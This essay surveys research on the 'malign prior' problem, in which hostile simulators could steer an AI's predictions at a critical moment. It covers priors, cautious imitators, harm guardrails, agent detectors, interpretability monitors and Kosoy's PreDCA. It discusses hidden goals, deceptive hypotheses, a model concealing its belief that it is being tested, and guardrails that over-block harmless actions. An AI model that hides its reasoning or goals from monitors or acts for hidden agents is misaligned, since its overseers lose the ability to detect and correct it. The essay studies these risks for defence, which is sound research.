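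Christiano's broader objection was that bridge rules are only one of several known flaws in a universal prior. Simulators can also benefit from the anthropic update, in which they consider only predictors whose decisions matter, and from a poor choice of programming language. Christiano found the approach frightening because an attacker could exploit any gap the designer left.

Kosoy doubted that most gaps are exploitable. A bias in the prior favours simulators whose own universe fits the bias. Agents who evolved in such a universe would tend to share the bias and therefore aim at other worlds that fit it, so most biases would change the weights of T and S by similar amounts. This is plausible for a bias towards some type of physics, but less so for the anthropic update, which the simulators would make but the prior would not include.

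Christiano preferred an AI that reasons at least as well as the agents in its hypotheses. If those agents can notice that certain decisions matter more and simulate only those, the AI should notice this too and take it into account. This would spare the designer from having to find every flaw in advance, but it would require an AI that no simulated civilisation could out-think on such questions.

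### Do hidden agendas cost extra bits?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that weighs theories about the world and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. The paper cites Christiano's 2016 argument and gives two reasons to expect an ordinary simplicity prior to deal with it already.

The first defence is a prior that gives longer theories less weight. A theory with a hidden agent needs extra bits to describe the agent. Just 10 bits of "agentic instructions" would divide its prior weight by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more bits.

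This is correct for a theory made of T plus an agent written in by hand. But the agents in S evolve from simple physics, as *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* had argued five years earlier, so the description of S contains no separate agentic instructions.

Even if S did need 10 extra bits to specify an agenda, it could still come out ahead of T by leaving out our physics and the camera's position. If those omissions saved 30 bits, S would be ahead by 20 bits, a factor of about a million. If they saved only 5 bits, T would be ahead by 5 bits, a factor of 32. The 10-bit difference, a factor of 1,024, is therefore informative only alongside an estimate of the savings, which the paper does not give.

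Second, adding an agent to a theory could make its predictions less accurate, which would lower its weight further. S avoids this loss because it gives every observation before the critical moment the same probability as T does.

A related argument about computing power is harder to dismiss. Scientist AI would use a neural network with a limited computing budget, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that any computation spent planning a takeover would make its other predictions worse. It also argues that such a network underrates theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out, and so comes to rely on theories that need less, much as people use chemistry where quantum physics is too hard to compute. Simulating a civilisation from its physics upwards would certainly take too much computation, but Christiano's AI reasons about such civilisations in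 the abstract, and a rough theory of what simulators probably want might take little. The paper says that this threat needs more research.

### Asking when plausible hypotheses disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a learner that tolerates S instead of trying to lower S's weight. The learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would and can hand any decision back to the human. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, and it updates their weights only on choices that the human makes.

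At each step the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer chooses. For each possible action $a$, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model $\pi$ in the top set gives it:

$$p(a)=\min_{\pi\in\text{top set}}\pi(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a p(a).$$

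It then performs action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and asks the human with the remaining probability, $\theta$. If the models agree, the lowest probabilities add up to 1, so it never asks. The more they disagree, the more often it asks.

The guarantees assume that the true model of the demonstrator is on the list, with prior weight $w$. The probability that it stays in the top set for ever is at least $1-\alpha/w$, so the designer should set $\alpha$ well below $w$. For $|A|$ possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is at most

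$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the sum over endless steps is finite, questions become rare, although they may never stop completely. As long as the true model stays in the top set, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's. Any event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the human in charge also stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the world does not react differently to the two. The imitator can therefore keep disasters rare without a definition of disaster.

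To apply the rule to the T and S example, suppose the observations are now a human's choices between two options, and a hostile agent computes these choices in S. The coin-toss model B is also on the list. Let $\alpha$ be 0.002, which keeps T in the top set forever with probability at least 99%. At first the imitator queries the human with probability 0.3, because B disagrees with T and S. B drops out of the top set after the human has answered 14 queries with the usual choice. The imitator then stops querying, because T and S agree.

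At the critical moment, T still gives the usual choice a probability of 0.8, but S predicts the other choice with certainty. T has a weight of about 0.4 and S about 0.6.

| | Usual choice | Other choice | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| T's prediction | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| S's prediction | 0 | 1 | |
| Imitator that samples from the mixture | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Cautious imitator | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

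An imitator that followed the mixture would make the choice S predicts 68% of the time. The cautious imitator makes it 20% of the time, exactly as often as the human would, and otherwise asks the human. If the human then makes the usual choice, S's prediction was wrong and its weight falls to zero. If the human makes the choice S predicted, the weight of S rises to 88%, but T remains in the top set and can still block the next attempt.

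S could also lower the probability of the usual choice only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.7. The imitator would then ask just 10% of the time, and each answer would provide little evidence about which hypothesis was right.

The proven bounds are very weak. With the numbers in this example, the bound on the sum of cubed asking probabilities is 33 billion. Even for a single step, the bound on unlikely events is informative only if the event has a probability below about $10^{-1390}$ under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues explain part of this weakness by noting that error bounds usually grow with $\ln(1/w)$ for a learner that averages over all hypotheses, but with $1/w$ for one that relies on the most probable. Their imitator resembles the second kind of learner, which includes BoMAI. They do not know whether better bounds are possible.

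The imitator did much better in a small test. It learned to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, using about half a million possible models of the human agent. A client would quit if there was strong evidence that the recommendations no longer matched their tastes. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this test is about $2\times10^{50}$. But none of the models was built to mislead the imitator, so the test does not show how often it would ask for help if many were.

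### How many questions malign hypotheses can force

A simplified version of the rule gives a much tighter count. Suppose every hypothesis predicts the human's next choice with certainty and drops out after its first mistake. Let $w_T$ be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and $w_M$ the total prior weight of the malign ones. The AI acts without asking only if the surviving hypotheses that predict a different choice have a total prior weight below $w_T$.

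This AI never acts wrongly, because the true hypothesis alone would be heavy enough to make it ask. Each question also eliminates hypotheses with a total weight of at least $w_T$. If all the false hypotheses are malign, the number of questions is therefore at most

$$\frac{w_M}{w_T}.$$

With weights of 0.3 for S and 0.2 for T, the ratio is 1.5, so S can cause only one question. The number of questions is highest when the malign weight is split among many hypotheses, each with about as much weight as the true one and each making its false prediction at a different time. The AI then has to expose them one at a time.

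In a 2021 discussion with Kosoy, Christiano agreed that this ratio determines the number of questions for Bayesian predictors of a deterministic human. If the human's choices are partly random, Christiano expected the number to grow with the square of the ratio, because malign hypotheses could then shift probabilities by small amounts that take many answers to detect.

The method is practical only if the ratio is moderate, and Christiano gave a significant probability to its being $2^{100}$ or more. An AI that asked $2^{100}$ questions at a billion a second would need 40 trillion years. A ratio of $2^{100}$ gives the malign hypotheses a 100-bit advantage in description length. Christiano thought this could happen because a designer's prior would contain several obvious mistakes, such as leaving out the anthropic update and facts that the simulators could learn from their own evolution. Kosoy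 conceded that a simulation hypothesis could greatly shorten the bridge rules by explaining why the AI finds itself at a moment suited to an attack, and responded by proposing the prior based on simplicity and ease of computation.

Kosoy also argued that if a simulation hypothesis compresses our physics so well, we are probably in a simulation. Christiano replied that the simplest good predictor might work by identifying which parts of reality matter for its predictions, and that this would not show that reality works that way. Kosoy later withdrew the argument.

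The denominator can include hypotheses other than T, because any hypothesis that keeps predicting correctly protects the AI just as well. One is D, in which the data come from some important decision-maker and no simulators are involved. By Cohen's best guesses in 2021, D outweighs S by 66 bits. The ratio would then be far below one, and S could not make the AI ask any questions. Cohen's estimates and Christiano's fear differ by more than 160 bits on the same quantity, and how much the AI has to ask depends on which is closer to the truth.

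Christiano raised two further problems. First, efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, as a trained neural network seems to, whereas the cautious rule has to consider the true hypothesis alongside all the malign ones. This could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by the same ratio. Second, waiting for a human may be unsafe if many AI systems stop to ask at once. For the first problem, Kosoy suggested ways to find rival hypotheses, such as training a second model to make the opposite prediction and comparing how easily it learns. For the second, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organise a world with many such systems.

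### Bounding harm by the worst plausible theory

The same top set can guard an AI that does not imitate anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use it to check each action that an agent proposes. Every theory $\tau$ in the set gives a probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail goes by the highest:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in\text{top set}}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau).$$

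If the true theory has prior weight $w$ and $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this inequality holds for every action at every time. The guardrail blocks an action when the right side exceeds a chosen limit. When the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule is eventually enough. It uses the estimate of the probability of harm from the theory that has the largest product of posterior weight and that probability.

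Suppose that T gives an action a 50% chance of causing harm, while S gives it 0.1% to get the action approved. If T has a weight of 0.4 and S has 0.6, the average is about 20%, and a guardrail that applied a 30% limit to the average would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses the maximum, which is 50%, so it blocks the action. As long as T is in the top set, S cannot lower the maximum below T's estimate, however much weight S gains.

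S can still cause the guardrail to block harmless actions by predicting that they are dangerous. If the guardrail always blocks an action, the AI never observes that it is safe, so S keeps its weight. The imitator can get evidence against S by asking the human what to do, but a guardrail that only blocks actions cannot. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. They note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and suggest that a human mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.

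Their experiment shows how much reward an agent can lose to this caution. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, for up to 25 steps, and "died" if any single reward exceeded a threshold. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with $\alpha$ close to zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, they rejected few actions, and the agent died often. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over all the theories.

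The same paper discusses a pair of theories much like BoMAI's two models of reward. Under one theory, the data show when harm has occurred, and under the other, they show when someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, no evidence can distinguish the two theories. With a small enough $\alpha$, both probably stay in the top set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, before any record has been false.

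A successor takes a different approach. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, continue the Scientist AI project and ask whether training might accidentally produce a dangerous predictor. The training objective measures how far a predictor is from the exact Bayesian posterior, and nothing in training rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would cause too much harm even behind a guardrail. At every stage of training,

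$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\cdot R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that fraction. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous and training can multiply that fraction by at most 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. The paper does not measure either number, but it argues that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training does not select for such errors.

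The bound covers errors relative to the posterior, but S is part of the posterior. Bengio and colleagues consider the worry that the posterior might explain the data through a hidden strategic actor, and reply that sustained harm would still require a pattern of departures from the posterior. But if S has 60% of the weight, a perfectly trained predictor gives the usual choice a probability of 0.32 at the critical moment without departing from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the exact posterior is safe behind its guardrail. In support, they suggest that under a broad prior, the mechanisms needed for a difficult harmful plan should occupy only a small part of the space of models, but this is the point at issue in the malign prior argument.

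## How to tell whether a world model contains an agent

Unlike the defences described so far, a filter has to examine the contents of hypotheses. It needs a test that identifies the agents in a hypothesis and a way to work out what they want.

### Which programs does a universe run?

One can treat an agent as a program that takes in everything the agent has seen and returns its next action. Finding agents then starts with finding programs, but a description of physics doesn't list the programs that run in it. With a permissive enough mapping from physical states to program states, one could read almost any program into the motion of a rock's atoms.

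Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a stricter rule in 2021 as part of a framework called infra-Bayesian physicalism (now "formal computational realism"). In this framework, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs, because the two can depend on each other. For example, if a program on a computer had a different output, the screen would look different. The hypothesis need not give the outputs exact probabilities, so it is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions.

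Such a hypothesis needs no bridge rule, because the AI knows its own source code and locates itself by working out where the universe runs that code and on what inputs. Kosoy and Appel designed the framework partly to remove the advantage that S, the world run by hostile agents, gets from its shorter bridge rule. They had not yet proved that an AI using the framework would learn faster or more safely.

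A mathematical operation called the bridge transform takes a hypothesis and works out which programs its universe runs. Consider a universe with one lamp and one program, whose output is either 0 or 1. The hypothesis gives the lamp these probabilities:

| Program's output | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the universe does not run the program, then changing the output should make no physical difference. Let $u(x)$ be the probability that the lamp is in state $x$ and the universe does not run the program. Since $u(x)$ must be the same whichever output is correct, it can't exceed the probability of $x$ in either row of the table. This limits it to 0.1 for "off" and 0.1 for "on", or 0.2 in total, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.8. For example, the program's output might determine the lamp's state 80% of the time and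 a coin toss the other 20%.

In general, if $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the two rows, Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability of the program not running is

$$1-d_{TV}(\phi_0,\phi_1),\qquad d_{TV}(\phi_0,\phi_1)=\tfrac12\sum_x|\phi_0(x)-\phi_1(x)|.$$

When there are many programs, the transform covers every way of replacing their outputs with other outputs. It discards replacements that contradict what the physical state reveals, and the rest must still satisfy the hypothesis.

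The transform only works if the hypothesis leaves the programs' outputs open. With ordinary probabilities instead of a credal set, almost every program would always count as running. Kosoy's example is the sum 2+2. Everyone knows the answer, so the physics could not fail to contain it.

The result is also only a lower bound. Even if a lamp's state does not depend on the program, the program could still be running, because a more detailed description of the same universe might include a computer too small to appear in the first. A filter based on the transform could therefore show that a hypothesis contains a certain agent, but not that it contains no agents.

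### Running a program or only knowing its output

Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, objected that the bridge transform can detect computations that a universe doesn't run. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory, while another searches for a model that would prove the theory consistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail. A universe that runs only one of them therefore has information about the output of both, and the transform counts both as running. Soto concluded that the transform detects the computations a universe has information about, and doubted that anyone could fix this without changing the framework substantially.

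Kosoy held that if two programs are known to be functionally equivalent and one is an uploaded human, the other is too. Soto replied with a harder case. Program P searches for a model of a theory. Program Q simulates a person in a room who gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction in that theory, and Q outputs whether the person screams. P's output determines Q's, but only Q involves a person.

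Kosoy answered that a simulated person has many outputs besides the scream, including everything else the person does in the room. A universe that runs only P has information about only that bit, so the transform does not find a person in it. Soto accepted this.

The answer works for people, but it means sufficiently detailed knowledge of an agent counts as running it. Suppose an AI in T works out how a hostile civilisation would respond to a great many situations. T would then contain information about those responses, and the transform might list the civilisation among the agents in T. A filter that deleted every hypothesis containing a hostile agent could therefore delete a hypothesis describing the ordinary world because someone in that world had studied a hostile agent.

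Kosoy was more concerned about the opposite error. A simulation might contain a copy of a person that is too rough to register as an agent. The definition might have to cover rough agents too, unless any adequate copy contains a real agent with similar goals.

### Scoring programs as agents

Most programs are not agents, so the detector also needs a measure of how well a program pursues a goal. Kosoy and Appel defined one in 2021. Let $G$ be a program, let $L(\pi)$ be the expected loss of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), and let $\xi$ be some baseline distribution over policies. In simplified notation, the physicalist intelligence of $G$ is

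$$g(G)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\bigl[L(\pi)\le L(G)\bigr].$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as $G$, then $g$ is 10. Each additional bit of $g$ means that policies at least as good as $G$ are half as common.

To use this formula, one has to know the goal already, because the goal defines the loss. If a system's goal is unknown, the detector has to search over possible goals, and the goal of doing exactly what the system does always fits perfectly. Even a rock perfectly achieves the goal of staying where it is. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have used this kind of reasoning to argue that one essentially cannot infer goals from behaviour alone.

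Kosoy disagrees, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a successor to $g$ that charges for complicated goals. It is called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

$$\mathrm{ADAM}(\pi)=\max_{U,\,\zeta}\Bigl[\min_{\pi'\succeq\pi}K(\pi')-K(U,\zeta)\Bigr].$$

Here $U$ is a candidate goal, $\zeta$ is a candidate prior for the agent, and $K$ is description length, as in the simplicity prior. The policies $\pi'\succeq\pi$ are those that do at least as well as $\pi$ at $U$ if $\zeta$ is the right prior. The first term is large if only complicated policies can match $\pi$, which shows that $\pi$ is good at something difficult. The second term is a penalty for the description length of the goal and the prior.

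Suppose that a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and plays chess well. The figures for the chess goal below are invented.

| Candidate goal | Shortest policy that does as well | Description of goal and prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 900 bits | 200 bits | 700 bits |
| Do exactly what this policy does | 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | about 0 |

The goal "do exactly what I do" has to contain a full description of the policy, so the penalty for the goal's length cancels everything the policy gains from achieving it perfectly. The rock scores close to zero under any goal, because its policy has a short description and a policy's score can exceed the length of its description by at most a constant. The idealised agent AIXI has an infinite score. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Even a long string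 of random actions should therefore score low, but Kosoy has only conjectured this.

The natural way to infer an agent's goal is to take whichever $U$ achieves the maximum or comes close to it, but more than one may qualify. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two computable goals, the goals differ locally only in scale and starting point. Kosoy later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true. Kosoy also expects the inference to be nearly exact only as the score approaches infinity. For agents with finite scores, a hostile goal and a harmless one might fit about equally well.

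Infra-Bayesian physicalism originally required an agent's goal to be one for which running more programs never made things worse, so no agent could consider any world worse than an empty one. People easily imagine fates worse than death, and a detector that could not represent such preferences would get their goals wrong. Kosoy has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

Together, the bridge transform and ADAM should give an agent detector, an operation that turns any hypothesis into a list of the agents it contains. So far this is more a definition than a tool, because no program can compute $K$ exactly, and Kosoy wrote in 2023 that little was known about ADAM beyond a few basic properties.

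### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a ...". A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

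The main example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability $p$, and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q$ and on the left otherwise. At first, $p$ is 0.75 and $q$ is 0.9. The table shows how the mouse's best choice changes with $p$ and $q$.

| $p$ | $q$ | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
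|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that switches sides in this way is adapting, so it counts as an agent. To find out what it wants, the experimenter also has to cut some of the causal links. The full procedure treats each variable's dependence on its causes as something that the experimenter can change, and calls it a mechanism:

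1. Hold everything fixed except two variables or mechanisms. Vary one and see whether the other responds. Repeat this for every pair to obtain a causal graph.
2. Wherever one mechanism responds to another, cut the second variable off from its effects. If the response continues, the system cares about that variable for its own sake. The mouse still responds to where the cheese tends to be, but if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to the ice. It therefore values cheese for its own sake and position only as a means.
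3. Cut the responding variable off from its own effects. If its mechanism still responds, the response was not for the sake of any consequence, and the link does not count. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, it stops caring about the cheese's location, so this link counts.
4. Each remaining link connects a goal to a decision. Decisions and goals that are linked together belong to one agent.

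Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure returns the correct agents, decisions and goals under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents always respond optimally to the changes and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

The same idea applies to S. Suppose that a particular picture at the critical moment would make the AI act in the simulators' favour, and the designer changes the AI so that this picture would make it act against them. Simulators in S who learned of the change would send a different picture, while the camera in T would show the same scene as before. The test can therefore distinguish T from S before their predictions diverge. But the designer would have to change the AI as the simulators see it and then recompute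 what they do, which may require simulating a whole civilisation. A human operator in T who chose what to show the AI would also adapt to the change, and a filter should not delete T for that reason.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. A finished thermostat would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same applies to an AI system whose training has ended and whose policy no longer changes. If the simulators in S built a fixed machine to send the pictures and then died out, the machine alone would fail the test, so the filter would have to include its builders.

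A system can also contain more than one agent. In a common design for AI systems that learn by trial and error, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their rewards. The procedure identifies these as two separate agents, since the actor seeks high ratings from the critic and the critic seeks accurate predictions. A diagram that doesn't show the actor as an agent wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings. Similarly, a filter that judged agents one at a time could miss a group whose members are harmful only in combination.

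Kenton and colleagues work through these toy cases by hand, assuming that the mouse, the actor and the critic behave optimally and deriving what the procedure would return. This checks the definition against intuition, but it doesn't measure how often the procedure would err on a system whose workings weren't already known.

### What behaviour does not reveal

A designer can know that something is an agent without knowing whether it is hostile. There are provable limits on how much the designer can learn from an agent's behaviour alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives such limits for an AI that chooses the best action according to an internal causal model. The paper assumes that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the AI was observed.

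In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure influences the outcome. An observer sees how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Doctors then give every patient another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level, and the observer wants to predict which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match everything the observer has seen but give different predictions for the new situation.

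| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far, according to either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the new drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the new drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The observer can infer only that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage is between −40 and +80 percentage points.

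The paper gives an exact condition for when an observer can rule out an action. If outcomes are simply good or bad and the observer has no other information about the case, the condition for ruling out action $d^*$ in a new situation $z$ reduces to

$$P_d(z,\text{good})+P_{d^*}(z,\text{bad})>1\quad\text{for some other action }d.$$

Here $P_d(z,\text{good})$ is how often the observer has seen situation $z$ together with a good outcome after action $d$. Neither term can exceed the frequency of $z$, so if the actions do not affect whether $z$ occurs, the observer can rule something out only if $z$ already made up more than half of the observed cases. The critical moment in S, by contrast, has never occurred. Observations in several environments narrow the range, but if the observer knows only that something will change and not how, no observations can rule out any action.

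Intentions are also hard to establish. Bellot and colleagues define an AI as intending to be fair if, according to its own model, a person's group makes no difference to the outcome. An observer can never conclude from an AI's behaviour that it intends to be unfair, because any behaviour is compatible with intending to be fair. Behaviour also can't show that the AI is close to fair. Beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to constrain. For example, the medical AI could believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of its patients.

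All of these results assume that the observer can see how well the AI achieves its actual goal. If the AI has a hidden goal that usually agrees with the visible one, the range of possible predictions widens. For example, if the two agree in 90% of the cases where the visible outcome is good, the range for treatment 1's advantage becomes −64 to +82 points. If the hidden goal has no known relation to the visible one, the observer can infer nothing. The designer is in this position with the simulators in S, because those who would never lie and those who are waiting for the critical moment have sent the same pictures so far.

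A filter that has the hypothesis in explicit form can learn more than an observer who sees only behaviour. The hypothesis is a program, so the filter can in principle compute what the agents in it would do in situations that have not occurred. ADAM takes such a complete policy as input, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure uses experiments on the agent's surroundings. The limits on behavioural evidence matter most when the designer cannot inspect the world model.

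### World models inside trained networks

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which hold no explicit list of weighted hypotheses, but they may still contain world models. In a conference poster on the same work, Bellot and colleagues list conditions under which an agent must have learned a world model, such as being able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment or performing well on a diverse enough set of simple tasks. These results do not show where in the network the model is or how to extract it.

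A network may also merge hypotheses that a filter needs to keep apart. In an example adapted from Kosoy and Appel, the lamp always shows the program's output under one hypothesis and always shows the opposite under another. Applied to either hypothesis alone, the bridge transform finds that the universe certainly runs the program. But if the two are averaged with equal weight, the lamp is on half the time whatever the output is, and the transform no longer finds the program. Agents in a mixture can disappear in the same way, so the detector has to examine each hypothesis before the averaging. A network trained to match the mixture's predictions outputs only the averaged predictions, so the designer has to look inside it to find any separate hypotheses.

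Interpretability research tries to do this. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to work mainly towards a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, by breaking the network into understandable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that a team at Google DeepMind made a year earlier.

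Lindsey gives a reason for urgency that also applies to filters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model does more of its thinking internally, people who read only its written reasoning will miss more, including any thoughts about who might be simulating it.

Translating internal activity into text has been more successful than explaining whole mechanisms. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One describes a list of numbers from inside the original model in words, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description. If it recovers them well, the description must contain much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed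 cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Independent methods supported these findings.

That is close to what a filter would look for, since "this is a test" and "this is a simulation" are both beliefs about who is behind the observations. But the training directly rewards descriptions only for letting the second copy recover the numbers, not for being true or readable. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

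Other methods detect individual concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a technique for reading out which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Their version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the result as preliminary.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic, arguing that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an early image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them do. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers would still have to work out which hypotheses about the world the neurons represent, and a simulator's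 plan might be spread over many neurons that each represent something ordinary.

A filter that relied on these tools would also risk finding agents that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Under standard statistical methods, activity in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. One obvious check on an agent detector would be to run it on random networks and count the hostile agents it reports.

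Even a reliable detector would not be enough to delete S from a network. In an explicit list, S has its own weight, which the designer can set to zero. In a network, the designer would have to find whatever makes it give the simulators' false prediction and remove that without damaging its model of the ordinary world. S and T agree on everything up to the critical moment, so the network may use the same parts for both.

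## The proposal to discard world models with hostile creators, and its revision

Kosoy's PreDCA protocol of 2022 uses an agent detector both to decide which hypotheses an AI may keep and to decide whose goals it should serve. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which a hypothesis describes a whole universe and the AI is one program among many in it. For each hypothesis, the AI takes these steps:

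1. List its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently.
2. If any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, delete the hypothesis.
3. Otherwise, decide which precursors are humans and infer their goals.
4. Act on a combination of those goals.

Step 2 filters out hypotheses in which some other kind of creature could have prevented the AI from existing, because Kosoy reasons that these are probably malign simulation hypotheses.

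### Who could have prevented the AI?

Let $G$ be the AI, $H$ another agent and $\Theta$ a hypothesis that contains them both. $H$ is a precursor of $G$ if $H$ has some policy $\sigma$ such that changing $\Theta$ to make $H$ follow $\sigma$ results in a universe where nothing runs $G$'s source code.

In T, the ordinary world, the engineer who started the AI's training run is a precursor because the engineer could have gone home instead. A medieval farmer who could have killed one of the engineer's ancestors and a wolf that could have eaten one are also precursors. A precursor need not have thought about AI. In S, the world run by hostile agents, the simulators are precursors because they could have left their computer switched off. The simulated engineers in S are also precursors, so the list for S contains everyone on the list for T, plus the simulators.

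Agents that exist only because of something the AI does can't be precursors. The detector doesn't vary the AI's policy when it determines which programs the universe runs, so it doesn't count such agents as running. This stops the AI from building a new agent with convenient goals and then serving it. It also removes a reason to tamper with people, because the AI serves them as they were before it changed them.

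### Hypotheses that already imply the AI's creation

The test can miss the agents it is meant to find when S leaves no doubt about their decision. Suppose S simply specifies that the simulators create the AI. The counterfactual in which they don't create it then contradicts S. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, this produces an inconsistent hypothesis, which can't be used to tell whether the AI exists.

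Kosoy gave some reasons to think that this would rarely matter. A hypothesis that fixes the simulators' decision might need a much longer description, and so have little weight. If a hypothesis leaves it completely open whether they create the AI, an infra-Bayesian AI plans for the worst case, in which it never exists. Its actions make no difference in that case, so the hypothesis doesn't affect what it does. Finally, the simulators might create the AI only if they predict that it will behave in a certain way. This resembles Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which someone fills a box based on a prediction of what the player will choose. Infra-Bayesian methods can handle such cases, and the precursor test then works. This last case is also the most natural reading of Christiano's story, in which simulators run the simulation only because they hope to influence a decision.

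Kosoy also proposed a repair, in which the AI examines $\Theta$ along with coarser hypotheses that are not much harder to describe. A coarser hypothesis allows everything that $\Theta$ allows and more. In the fuller version, the AI takes all the coarser hypotheses in the simplicity prior, supposes in each that $H$ acts differently, and rescales the result.

For example, suppose that $\Theta$ says the simulators flip a switch and the AI runs. Two coarser versions are:

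- Linked: the simulators may or may not flip the switch, and the AI runs only if they do.
- Open: the simulators may or may not flip the switch, and the AI may run either way.

If the simulators leave the switch alone, the linked version implies that the AI does not run, while the open version leaves open whether it runs. If these were the only two versions and the linked one were three bits shorter, it would have eight times the weight, and the probability that the AI doesn't exist would be at least 8/9. If the open version were three bits shorter, that minimum would be only 1/9. The second case is a serious possibility, because a statement that anything may happen is usually short. The repaired test therefore needs a threshold for how probable it must be that the AI doesn't exist. Kosoy left questions about partial probabilities for later.

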